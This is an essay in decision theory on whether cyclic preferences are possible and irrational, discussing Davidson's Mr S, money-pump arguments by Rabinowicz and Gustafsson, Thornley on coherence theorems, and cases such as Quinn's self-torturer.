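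If preferring a to b means placing a above b in a single ordering of all the options, then it is very plausible that a cycle shows a lack of preferences. No ordering places a above b, b above c, and c above a, so someone whose comparisons form a cycle has not ordered the three options, even if they say they have.

The view is much more doubtful if preferring a to b means favouring a for some reason when comparing just those two, and being ready to act accordingly. Mr S can favour the full professorship over the associate professorship because of its prestige, whatever he thinks about the assistant professorship. The full professorship's greater prestige is a good explanation of why he turned the associate post down, and it would be just as good if we learned that he also favours the assistant post over the full professorship.

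Davidson's comparison with length leaves room for both conceptions. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the third cannot be longer than the first. But it is logically possible that, when we compare them in pairs, the first sticks out beyond the second, the second beyond the third, and the third beyond the first. We infer that a rod is longer from the fact that it sticks out, so if the three results conflict, we withdraw at least one inference, but we need not deny that each rod stuck out when we looked. Similarly, a cycle may show that Mr S has no overall ordering of the posts, but he may still favour a over b, b over c, and c over a.

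Many discussions of cycles concern preferences in this pairwise sense. Andreou and Thoma (2024), for example, disagree about how far a theory of rationality based on preferences alone can deal with someone with cyclical preferences. Their disagreement would make little sense if such a person had no preferences.

### How much consistency interpretation requires

Davidson's premises exclude someone whose attitudes are confused everywhere, but not someone with one cycle in her preferences. A defender of Davidson could reply that favouring a over b is itself an attitude, so we can attribute it only to someone who is largely consistent. But someone with one cycle can still be largely consistent, and Davidson doesn't ask for more than that. He says that an interpreter has to allow some slack for error, and that no simple theory of a person will make her consistent throughout.

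We understand Mr S's cycle only because so much else about him makes sense. He wants more money and more prestige, he knows what each post offers, and he is willing to give up some of one for enough of the other. These attitudes are the background that Davidson says an interpreter needs, and without them we would have no reason to think that Mr S was comparing jobs.

The comparison with length suggests an answer to this objection. Davidson says that, given a few more assumptions about measurement, we cannot consistently rank any object by length unless transitivity holds without exception. A cycle of preferences can spread in a similar way if a person satisfies the independence axiom, by which adding the same component to two lotteries does not change how she ranks them. Let d be any other outcome, such as a year's unpaid leave. From a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, independence gives

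½a + ½d ≻ ½b + ½d,
½b + ½d ≻ ½c + ½d,
½c + ½d ≻ ½a + ½d.

This is a new cycle, and there is another for every choice of d and every probability above 0 that we substitute for the first ½. So one cycle among jobs implies infinitely many cycles among lotteries.

However, every lottery in these new cycles contains one of the three posts. If Mr S's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms everywhere else, the theorem still applies to lotteries over the other outcomes and assigns those outcomes utilities. We can set the three posts aside and measure the rest, just as we could set aside three troublesome rods and go on measuring the others. His remaining preferences still provide the background that makes him intelligible.

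We can also describe evidence that ought to convince us of a cycle. Suppose Mr S makes his three choices in one afternoon and repeats them every month for a year, always for the same reasons. He looks at all three preferences together, sees that they form a cycle, and stands by each of them. An interpreter could still insist that he changes his mind between questions, always in the same pattern, or that he does not understand the word "prefer", or she could redescribe the posts to remove the cycle. But Davidson holds that we should judge interpretations by their overall cogency, and the most cogent interpretation of Mr S is that he has cyclic preferences.

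Davidson may not have wanted to deny this. In "Hempel on Explaining Action" he refuses to call the axioms of decision theory necessarily true, or analytic, or part of what we mean by "prefers". He calls his point "sceptical, and relative": we have no clear idea what would show the theory to be false, and we must strain to interpret "preferred to" as transitive. This leaves open the possibility that we try to find such an interpretation and fail.

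### A requirement that nobody could violate

Decision theorists usually present transitivity as advice, which would be pointless if cyclic preferences were impossible. Savage thought that the more important use of his theory was as a set of "criteria of consistency for us to apply to our own decisions". *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* gives the example of Yolanda, who prefers blueberries to strawberries. If she also prefers cherries to blueberries, then she ought to prefer cherries to strawberries.

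Piper raises a related difficulty about change over time in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. As Davidson says, decision theory restricts a person's dispositions to choose at a single time. A charitable interpreter can therefore treat every apparent violation as a change of preference, and Piper concludes that the restrictions are "vacuously inviolable". The difficulty is real when we have only a sequence of choices. It is less serious when a person considers all three preferences at once and affirms each, because the restriction then gives her a reason to drop one. This is also why it suits Savage's purposes better to read his missing preference as "not any more" a preference than as never having been one.

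Davidson answers the charge that his requirement cannot guide anyone by pointing out that people who reason badly still have reasons, and that we must know what those reasons are before we can call them bad. On this view, a person's attitudes have to be consistent on the whole before we can criticise her for being inconsistent on a particular point. Nobody can have attitudes without overall consistency, but people do fall short of full consistency, and they can then use the standard to see what to correct.

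This answers the objection only by allowing that someone can have cyclic preferences. Davidson relies on the same possibility when, like Ramsey, he points out that a bettor could make someone with irrational preferences lose money whatever happens, since only someone who really has such preferences could lose money because of them.

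## Money pumps and what a cycle costs the person who has it

Davidson and colleagues described how the department head could profit from Mr S's cycle. Mr S prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate post at $5,500, the associate post to the assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. He starts with the assistant post. The head offers him the associate post "for a small consideration", and Mr S pays $25. He then pays another $25 for the full professorship. As he starts to walk away, the head realises that Mr S would rather have the assistant post and begins a third offer. The original text, which Levy quotes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), breaks off in the middle of that offer. If Mr S pays again, he is back in the post he started with, $75 poorer, and the head can repeat the offers.

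Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz separates the usual argument from money pumps into two steps. The first is that an exploiter can lead someone with cyclic preferences through a series of paid trades back to where she started. The second is that her vulnerability to this shows that her preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz accepts the first step but rejects the second.

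As a warning about losing money, the story is weak, because few people ever meet such a department head. David Lewis wrote of the Dutch book, the parallel argument about Ramsey's cunning bettor, that there "aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that we can refuse to deal with them. He thought the important point was that the victim has two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction. In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper similarly reads Davidson and colleagues as saying that the bribes put a price on each of Mr S's irrational choices, which would be just as irrational if nobody charged him for them.

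On this reading, the loss is a sign that his preferences are defective. But ignorance or short-sightedness could also explain the loss, so the argument has to rule them out.

### Seeing the offers coming

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that Mr S does not have to keep paying. Once Mr S sees what is happening, he can refuse the next swap. He need not "act as if he wore blinders" (quoted in Rabinowicz).

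Schick is right about the original story, in which Mr S treats each offer as if it were the last. If he doesn't know that more offers are coming, the head is exploiting his ignorance, and we learn nothing about his preferences. Defenders of the argument now accept that the victim must know the whole series of offers in advance. But a victim who knows this can plan. The usual method is backward induction, which means working out what one would choose at the last decision, taking that as given when considering the decision before it, and so on back to the first.

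To apply this to the department head's offers, suppose that the bribes come out of Mr S's salary, that deductions this small do not change how he ranks the posts, and that the head makes no more offers once Mr S refuses one. We start with the third offer and work backwards.

| Offer | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: full to assistant | Assistant post at $5,925 | Full post at $4,950 | Accept |
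| Second: associate to full | Assistant post at $5,925, because he would accept the third offer | Associate post at $5,475 | Refuse |
| First: assistant to associate | Associate post at $5,475, because he would refuse the second offer | Assistant post at $6,000 | Accept |

Mr S pays $25 for a post he prefers to the one he had, and then stops trading. He has made an ordinary purchase, so the pump has failed, even though his preferences are still cyclic. By 2000, Rabinowicz could describe the claim that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences as the modern view.

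### An exploiter who repeats his offers

Rabinowicz had held this view himself until the autumn of 1997, when he found a pump that works even on someone with foresight. The pump has three stages and requires a persistent exploiter, so if Mr S refuses an offer, the head repeats it at the next stage. In a simplified version, the first two swaps are free and only the last, from the full post back to the assistant post, costs $25. Let c⁻ be the assistant post with $25 less. Mr S prefers c⁻ to a, just as he prefers c to a.

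At the last stage he accepts whatever the head offers, since it is always something he prefers to what he has. At the second stage there are two cases:

- If he accepted the first offer, he now has b. Swapping b for a will lead him to c⁻ at the last stage. If he refuses, he will get the same offer again and end with a. He prefers c⁻ to a, so he swaps.
- If he refused the first offer, he still has c. Swapping c for b will lead him to a at the last stage. If he refuses again, he will end with b. He prefers a to b, so he swaps.

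So at the first stage, accepting leads to c⁻ and refusing leads to a. Mr S accepts, makes all three swaps, and pays $25 for the post he started with. In the table, he was safe because he could keep the associate post by refusing the second offer, but here refusing an offer only postpones it.

This pump is weak because it relies on what Mr S would do after making a mistake. Backward induction assumes that he would choose rationally, and trust himself to do so, even at points he could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that someone who has just acted irrationally has reason to doubt himself, and that irrational choices may become a bad habit.

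The pump can fail if Mr S expects that, after accepting the first offer, he would choose badly and end with b. He would then refuse the offer, because he would see the first choice as one between b and a. Accepting would therefore be irrational, and the bad choices he expects would come only after that irrational choice. So his expectation is consistent with his being rational as long as he has made no earlier mistake.

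### Paying in advance

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed a simpler pump to avoid this problem. Mr S has the assistant post, and the head makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as Mr S accepts one:

1. Pay $25 to keep c and hear no more offers.
2. Swap c for a.
3. Swap c for b.

Mr S would accept the third offer, since he prefers b to c. The second offer would therefore be a choice between a now and b later, and he would take a. So the first offer is a choice between c⁻ now and a later, and he pays the $25. He could have kept c for free by refusing all three offers.

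Every choice that backward induction recommends to Mr S ends the series, so we need not assume anything about how he would behave after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then Mr S is still rational when he hears the second. Suppose it is rational to refuse that one too. Then he can expect to choose rationally at the third and take b. But he prefers a, which he could get by accepting the second offer, so refusing it is not rational. He would therefore accept it and end with a. He can foresee this when he hears the first offer, and he prefers c⁻, which he would get by accepting, to a. So refusing the first offer is not rational.

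The same method works for cycles of any length, and for any sum of money if the victim's preferences are stable enough. One version opens with a demand for $1,000,000.02 and lowers the price by a cent with each offer. This would take about a hundred million offers and a victim willing to pay one more cent to move up a step in his cycle however much the options already cost. Mr S, on $6,000 a year, would probably not be willing. But the argument works even if the loss is small. Schick himself pointed out that any payment for something the victim could have kept for free is enough.

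### What the upfront pump assumes

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson lists the assumptions behind the upfront pump:

- The agent uses backward induction, at least at points she can reach without choosing irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Someone who prefers one option to another would still prefer it at some small cost.
- What it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, and not on options that are no longer available.
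- The series of offers is possible.
- If certain preferences would force a person to be irrational in some possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation.

The fourth assumption excludes resolute choice, Edward McClennen's policy of adopting a plan and later keeping to it. That policy would let Mr S refuse all three offers. Schick questioned how we describe what Mr S ends up with. Mr S prefers the assistant post less $25 to the full post, but he might prefer the full post to "the assistant post less $25, when I could have kept the $25". If so, he will refuse to pay in advance, even though his original three preferences are unchanged.

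Gustafsson replies that if we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, no behaviour will violate acyclicity, because some description will always remove the cycle. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it requires indifference in this case. His objection to unlimited division is convincing, but his claim about this case is harder to accept, because many people would mind having paid for something they already had, and that isn't obviously irrational.

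Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that people with cyclic preferences could protect themselves by what he calls self-regulation. Roughly, they should avoid any step that might lead, through individually rational choices, to something they would not have chosen from a list of everything available. Mr S would not choose c⁻ from a list that included c, so he should refuse to pay in advance. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still shows that refusing is irrational. He also describes a pump that self-regulation does not stop. In a version with the three posts, Mr S has a ticket that will give him one of them, each equally likely. The head offers to leave him alone for $25. If Mr S refuses, the head will wait for the draw and then offer him, for $50, the post he prefers to the one he has won.

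Mr S knows that he would accept. He would pay to swap a for c, b for a, or c for b, depending on which post he won. He would still have an equal chance of each post, but with $50 less. He therefore pays $25 now. Self-regulation cannot help, because both courses lead to something worse than the ticket he already has. Oddly, he regards the swap as an improvement whichever post he wins, yet the swaps leave his chances of getting each post unchanged.

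Two other money pumps don't rely on backward induction, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find problems with both. In Tom Dougherty's, the victim starts with one unit of each of three goods and makes three swaps. She prefers to make each swap whether or not she makes the others, yet she ends with the same three goods and less money. The pump needs goods that come in units, so it fails for professorships, because nobody can hold three at once. In John Cantwell's, whatever the victim chooses first, she pays for something she could have had for free. But she may end up with something she prefers to what she had at the start, so it isn't clear that anyone has exploited her.

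### A single choice among all three

In 2013 Gustafsson argued that the series of offers is unnecessary. The department head could put three contracts on his desk and tell Mr S to take one. As Davidson and colleagues had noted, Mr S would prefer another post whichever one he took, so Gustafsson concluded that he has to choose irrationally. Because Mr S has no swaps to refuse, Gustafsson called Schick's and McClennen's objections irrelevant.

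Piper agrees that the bribes don't matter, but she thinks that the sequence does. She argues in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that if Mr S makes only one choice, the contract he takes is not one "over which another is preferred", because the choice itself settles what he prefers. If he takes the associate post, that is his most preferred option, and any ranking he forms in a single act will be transitive. He can have a cycle only if he made conflicting choices earlier, so she concludes that cyclic choice, and therefore the money pump, necessarily takes time.

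Piper's argument relies on the theory of revealed preference. She acknowledges this and says that Davidson and colleagues accepted the theory, but she does not. It is hard to imagine one piece of behaviour that reveals two inconsistent preferences, and in a footnote she calls this "more than sufficient reason to reject" the theory.

Gustafsson's case is easy to describe if we don't assume revealed preference. Mr S already judges a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a when he walks into the office, and he still does after signing one of the contracts. Piper says that Gustafsson would need an account of preference that explains how someone can choose one option while most preferring another, but Mr S does not most prefer any of the three. Gustafsson needs to explain only how Mr S can choose one post while preferring another to it, and the view that preferences are judgments explains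 that.

Even if preferences are dispositions to choose, a person can have all three dispositions that form a cycle before she acts on any of them, though it may take three choices to reveal the cycle.

Levy makes a better objection to the single choice. Mr S's three preferences each concern a choice between two posts. Gustafsson assumes that they determine how good each post is when all three are available, but they may not. Mr S might prefer c to a when those are the only two posts, and still be content to take a when he could also have b. Gustafsson answered a similar worry by saying that we need not know which post Mr S would take, only that he would take one. Levy replies that we learn nothing about his preferences among three posts by forcing him to choose. A defender of cyclic preferences can add that the argument assumes what it should prove, since she does not accept that it is always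 irrational to choose one option while preferring another.

Rabinowicz had already drawn a distinction relevant to this objection, between benign and vicious cycles. A cycle is benign if at least one of the options is worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. Choosing once from all the options is a problem only for someone with a vicious cycle.

One reason to keep the sequence is that, at each stage of the upfront pump, backward induction reduces Mr S's decision to a choice between two outcomes, which his preferences do cover. Rabinowicz's pump with repeated offers also works against people with benign cycles. Levy thinks the argument fails with or without the sequence. But against the version with a sequence, he relies on the objections of Schick and McClennen, and the upfront pump was designed to meet Schick's objection.

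### Whether the loss is a reason to change

Even if the upfront pump works, it shows only that Mr S would pay in that situation. We still need a reason to conclude that his preferences are irrational now. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson says that there is no rational luck. On his view, whether a person is rational cannot depend on whether she happens to meet an exploiter, however unlikely the meeting is.

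Rabinowicz compares Mr S with someone whose present degrees of belief do not fit the ones she expects to have later. A persistent bettor can exploit her too, and Rabinowicz questions whether this shows that either of them is irrational. Brian Hedden suggests that the successive stages of Mr S's life might be like the two people in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is rational for them and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners get into trouble because they want different things, whereas Mr S has the same preferences throughout and should be able to coordinate with himself. This is a good reply, because if his circumstances, knowledge and reasoning are not to blame for the loss, his preferences are the obvious remaining explanation.

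In the original story, Mr S ends with the assistant post at $5,925. He prefers the same post at $6,000, so he has lost. But he also prefers the post at $5,925 to the full post at $4,950, the full post to the associate post at $5,475, and the associate post to the assistant post at $6,000. By his own preferences, each of the three trades was an improvement, yet he is worse off when the last post is compared directly with the first. He could still ask why he should reform because of that one comparison and ignore the other three.

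The answer doesn't come from the pump alone. In each of the three swaps, he gave up some salary for rank or some rank for salary, and he could have misjudged how much one was worth in terms of the other. The assistant post at $5,925 differs from the same post at $6,000 only in its lower salary, so he has no trade-off to weigh. If he has to doubt one of the four comparisons, it should not be that one.

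This gives him a reason to revise at least one of his original preferences, but no reason to revise any particular one. As Eliezer Yudkowsky says in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, any consistent ordering would stop a person paying to go in circles. Of the six strict orderings of the posts, Mr S can reach three by reversing one preference and the other three by reversing two. To choose among them, he has to reconsider how much salary a higher rank is worth.

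In practice a cycle probably does most people little harm. To pump Mr S, the department head must know his preferences, control all three posts and be willing to take each one back. Gustafsson says his argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Etchart has suggested that competition between exploiters would bring down the price of each swap. Gustafsson answers that the victims would still lose their money, but less of it per swap. Even without an exploiter, though, Yudkowsky points out that someone whose preferences send them in circles between cities will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

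### From cycles to the other axioms

Suppose Mr S responds by becoming indifferent between the assistant post and the full one, which removes the cycle but leaves his preferences intransitive. The head can still charge him $25 for the associate post and $25 for the full one, then offer to swap the full post for the assistant post at no charge. *Money pumping*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, counts a series like this as a pump, because Mr S finds every trade at least acceptable. But he can avoid the loss by declining the last trade, which goes against none of his preferences. Mongin discusses Gustafsson's 2010 attempt to close this gap in the argument by replacing the three options with lotteries and adding a dominance principle.

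Some writers on AI safety make a much stronger claim, that "coherence theorems" show that any agent we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms with utility functions and does not involve losses, while money pumps depend on assumptions that we can deny. His main example is completeness. Suppose a woman cannot rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, and still cannot when the egg comes with the loss of a dollar. She might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar. But her preferences do not require either swap, and she can avoid the loss by never choosing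 anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Thornley proves that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee her choices. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they would fail without it. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the title is wrong, and that Thornley would need a more compelling argument against completeness and would have to consider other ways of reaching the same conclusion. *Money pumping* holds that people are vulnerable only to the extent that they depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Thornley can agree, because it does not follow that everyone who departs from them is vulnerable.

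The upfront pump against cycles does not assume completeness, and Thornley's policy does not make Mr S's cycle harmless. If Mr S followed the policy, he would refuse to pay the $25. He would then refuse the full post, because he likes it less than c⁻, which he has already turned down, and refuse the associate post, because he likes it less than the full post. He would keep the assistant post for free, but only by turning down the associate post, which he prefers. The woman with the egg never has to turn down an option she prefers to the one she keeps. Money pumps therefore make a stronger case against cycles than for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as a whole.

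## Cases in which cyclic preferences look reasonable

A money pump can give someone with cyclic preferences a reason to change at least one of them, but she may find good reasons to keep each one. Defenders of cyclic preferences have described several people in this position. Their opponents reply that at least one of the preferences is a mistake, or that the person should not act on all of them.

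### Doing better on most criteria

A tenant is choosing among three flats. She cares about rent, size and the journey to work, and she prefers one flat to another if it is better on at least two of these.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $800 | 40 m² | 20 minutes |
| b | $900 | 60 m² | 30 minutes |
| c | $1,000 | 50 m² | 10 minutes |

Suppose someone is comparing three flats on price, size and distance from work, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of these criteria. She prefers a to b because a is cheaper and closer to work, b to c because b is cheaper and larger, and c to a because c is larger and closer. Each criterion ranks the flats transitively, so the cycle comes only from the way she combines them. Majority voting can produce a cycle in the same way, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Three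 voters with transitive rankings can produce majorities for a over b, b over c, and c over a.

Her rule is attractive because she never has to decide how many square metres a shorter journey is worth. But it makes the size of each advantage irrelevant. If the rent on flat c rose to $5,000, the rule would still favour c over a, and few tenants would accept that ranking.

The cycle can disappear once she considers how large the differences are. Suppose that $100 a month, 10 m² and ten minutes matter equally to her. Flat a is then better than b by one unit on rent and one on the journey, but worse by two units on size, so the two flats are equally good overall. The same is true of the other pairs. Any other fixed rates of exchange also put the flats in a transitive order. If she assumes that a flat that is better on two criteria is better overall, she has misjudged the flats.

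### Fred's lunch

Baumann finds a similar limitation in an early example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, which leaves out how large the differences between the options are. Baumann's own example includes them. Fred is hungry and sets out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. On the way he remembers that he could have a plate of spaghetti for $4, which he would like much better. The extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he changes his mind. Then he thinks of a saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6, and changes his mind again for the same reason. But the saltimbocca costs $4 more than the pizza, and that difference does matter to him. He isn't fond enough of saltimbocca to pay it, so he goes back to the pizza.

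Fred resembles Mr S, who disregarded $500 of salary but not $1,000. Baumann adds numbers for what Fred gains or loses with each change of plan:

| Change of plan | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so Fred prefers to make every change. The taste figures add up to zero because he ends with the pizza he started with. The money figures add up to 0.797, even though he also ends with the price he started with. If each price had its own value, and the money figures were differences between those values, they would add up to zero too. The three totals could not then all be positive, and there would be no cycle.

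Baumann calls Fred's money criterion non-linear, because doubling a price difference far more than doubles its importance. He distinguishes this from the idea that an extra dollar matters less to people who have more dollars. That idea concerns the value of amounts of money, whereas Fred's numbers are values only of price differences.

Baumann concludes that rationality requires transitive preferences only when they are based on a single criterion, or on several criteria that are all linear. Someone with two or more criteria, at least one of them sufficiently non-linear, can have cyclic preferences without being irrational. Baumann contrasts Fred with Kurt, who cares only about taste but prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Baumann calls Kurt irrational because nothing explains his cycle. Fred's cycle comes from two ordinary features of human choice,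 and Baumann thinks Fred can do no better than pick one of the meals.

One objection is that Fred should decide how good each meal is, given its price, before comparing them. Baumann answers that no option has a value by itself, because to desire something is always to prefer it to something else. Even if that is right, it doesn't support cycles, because von Neumann and Morgenstern also derived utilities from comparisons, and people's comparisons can fit together in a single order.

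A better objection is that Fred can spend the money on other things. If he has the pizza instead of the saltimbocca, he keeps $4, and he gives up the same $4 if he upgrades twice at $2 each. If he values that $4 at 0.799, he must value at least one of the two $2 payments at about 0.4 or more. That is more than the 0.3 he gains in taste from each upgrade, so at least one upgrade isn't worth the money.

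Baumann could reply that Fred cares about differences in price for their own sake, perhaps because he hates paying three times as much as he needs to. But then the meals differ in more than taste and cost, and a fuller description of them might remove the cycle. If Fred cares only about taste and what his money will buy, his cycle is a mistaken judgment, though an easy one to make, because he twice treats a $2 difference as negligible and then counts the $4 total.

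### The self-torturer

Baumann also adds money to the coffee cup example, paying the drinker one cent for every extra grain of sugar. She now always prefers the sweeter of two neighbouring cups, rather than being indifferent between them. But she would find a cup with 10,000 grains so disgusting that even $100 would not persuade her to drink it.

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised the best-known case of this kind in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He has tried the settings and cannot feel any difference between neighbouring ones, so he always prefers the next setting, which makes him $10,000 richer. At setting 1,000, however, he is in such pain that he would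 give back all $10 million to return to 0.

If the self-torturer follows each of his preferences, he ends up in agony. He cannot return to 0 and start again, so this is not a money pump. Quinn thought the self-torturer's preferences were both cyclic and reasonable, and that he should nevertheless stop before the end.

#### Whether every step can feel the same

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that Quinn's description is contradictory. Suppose the man records how he feels at each setting on many occasions, in words such as "no discomfort" or "great pain". They count two settings as feeling the same if he uses each description equally often at both. If setting 0 causes no discomfort and every setting feels the same as the one before, then setting 1,000 causes no discomfort either. So at least one step must change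 how often he uses some description. For example, he might report slight discomfort 18 per cent of the time at setting 10 and 19 per cent at setting 11.

This does not require him to detect every difference, however small. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare him with a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If we raise the voltage in tiny steps, the reading usually stays the same, but at some step it must change from 0 to 1.

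The self-torturer might be unable to tell neighbouring settings apart when he switches between just those two. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, add that he may care only about how he feels now, not about how often he would describe it differently at other times. They also point out that the puzzle arises even if he can feel each step, since most people would accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum but would not accept agony for any sum.

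#### Elson's comparison with a heap

If the steps are slight but perceptible, we can use the same argument as for Fred. Suppose the harms of the separate steps add up to the whole harm, and the benefits to the whole benefit. If 1,000 steps together do more harm than good, at least one of them must do more harm than good, and we then have to explain why no step seems to.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, explains this by comparing the case with the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap. If it always did, we could start with 10,000 grains, remove them one at a time, and still have a heap when only five were left. So some removal must leave something that isn't a heap, though we can't say which.

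Elson first gives a version with precise, made-up numbers. Each step brings 5 units of benefit, and the total disutility of the pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting number. The tenth step adds a little over 4 units of disutility, so it is worth taking, but the eleventh adds nearly 6, so the man should stop at 10. In real life his preferences are less exact, and instead of a single best setting there is a zone in which it is vague whether another step is worth the money. He should stop somewhere in that zone.

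Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the puzzle of the self-torturer is a sorites, because at each step he asks whether a little more pain is worth the money, not whether he has reached the last bearable pain. Elson replies that "worth the money" can also be vague.

Elson therefore rejects the cycle. He thinks the man is wrong to believe that moving to the next setting always leaves him better off, although the man may not be able to say where he goes wrong. Elson admits that he cannot solve the version in which the steps are truly imperceptible. Pain is bad only because of how it feels, so it is hard to see how anyone could justify refusing $10,000 to avoid a difference he could not feel.

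#### Keeping the preferences and stopping anyway

Tenenbaum and Raffman leave the man's preferences as they are and grant that they may be rational. They compare him with someone writing a book. She would often rather read another newspaper article, and no single minute of work will decide whether she finishes. But if she always did what she would rather do, she would never finish. In their view, the project requires her to work enough over the whole period, but not at any particular minute. It also permits her to work when, considering that minute alone, she would prefer to read.

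The self-torturer has two such projects, living a fairly pain-free life and making money. The first permits him to stop even though he prefers the next setting, but the second means he should not stop too early. He is rational if he ends with an acceptable amount of both, even if he planned to stop at setting 25 and went on to 26.

This account explains why a single offer can differ from a series. Barry has chronic back pain, as bad as the self-torturer's pain at a setting where the self-torturer might reasonably stop. Researchers offer Barry $100,000 for one injection that will make his pain worse by an amount he cannot detect. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he may accept, and perhaps must. An orthodox theorist has to say that if the increase is not worth the money in the series, it is not worth it in a single offer either.

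Elson can allow Barry to accept if his pain falls in the vague zone. The two accounts differ on someone already in severe pain, for whom Elson thinks another step is clearly not worth it. Elson and Tenenbaum also disagree about whether there is a last point at which one can safely go on. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum rejects the thought that there must be a last moment at which he can stop listening to the radio without spoiling his baking. Elson, by contrast, thinks the series has a best stopping point, though a vague one.

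Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, also accepts that the self-torturer's preferences can be rational and cyclic, but thinks people usually misdescribe the problem. They say that he ends up with something that he disprefers to what he started with. He does prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000, but he also prefers setting 1 to setting 0, and for every option in a cycle there is another that he prefers. He therefore has no ranking from top to bottom in which setting 1,000 could come far down.

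To explain why the self-torturer should stop, Andreou distinguishes comparing two options from judging a single option as, for example, good or terrible. Only the comparisons go in a circle, so he should not end up with a terrible option when a good one was available, even if each step seemed an improvement. Duncan MacIntosh disagrees, arguing in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) that it is not irrational to choose in line with intransitive preferences. He thinks the self-torturer should go all the way to 1,000 if he really has such preferences.

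Baumann defends other cycles but gives us a reason to doubt this one. He holds that a good option is always better than a neutral one, and a neutral one better than a bad one, so a cycle can include only good options or only bad ones. Setting 0 leaves the man's life as it was, so we can call it neutral. He prefers the early settings to setting 0, so they are good, and he prefers setting 0 to the last settings, so they are bad. So somewhere on the dial a good setting comes directly before one that is not good, and the man prefers the later one. By Baumann's principle, that preference is a mistake. The same applies to Baumann's coffee drinker if she would rather have no coffee than the last cup.

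Andreou would let the man keep that preference but tell him not to act on it. Elson would tell him that he is wrong about some step, but the man can't find out which, so the practical advice is much the same. The self-torturer so has good reason not to act on every pairwise preference, whether or not they are all sound. The case doesn't show that cyclic preferences can be rational, because Elson can explain why every step looks worthwhile without assuming that every step is worthwhile.

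### From torture to a hangnail

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have used long series of this kind to argue that "better than" itself is not transitive. Andreou notes that Quinn, by contrast, calls "better than" transitive, but doubts that he can do so consistently if "better" means better at serving the man's preferences.

Baumann summarises a typical argument of this kind, known as a spectrum argument. It begins with three days of severe torture. Each later pain in the series is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer, so it seems worse overall. The series ends with a hangnail that lasts for a very long time. If the duration doubles at each step, the pain after thirty steps lasts almost nine million years. Transitivity implies that the hangnail is worse than the torture, but many people think the torture is worse. Preferences that follow all these judgments are cyclic.

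Temkin explains this by saying that the relevant factors, or how much they matter, can change with the pair we are comparing. A big difference in duration outweighs a small difference in intensity when we compare neighbouring pains, but torture is so much more intense than a hangnail that duration hardly counts. On this view, no single scale of badness includes every pain, so we have no reason to expect the comparisons to form an order.

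Baumann avoids this explanation when he defends Fred because he thinks it invites the charge of triviality. Transitivity unsurprisingly fails if we change the rules between comparisons. He also doubts that we can compare intensity with duration as precisely as the argument requires. Temkin can answer the first worry because a single rule could cover every comparison: judge two pains by duration when they are similarly intense, and by intensity otherwise. But this answer raises another objection.

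Voorhoeve and Binmore describe how people use rules of this sort to make choices easier, and argue that the rules mislead them in a long series. They have in mind the self-torturer with slight but perceptible steps. Their simplest example, adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky, has only three options, which we can take to be job applicants:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
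| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

An employer scores applicants on intelligence and experience, and treats two scores as similar if they differ by no more than 1. If two applicants are similar on only one criterion, she decides by the other. If they are similar on neither, she prefers the more intelligent one. She prefers x to y and y to z, because each pair is similar in intelligence and the first applicant has more experience. But x and z are not similar on either criterion, so she prefers z, who is more intelligent. Her preferences form a cycle because she ignores the small differences in intelligence between x and y and between y and z, but counts their sum when she compares x and z.

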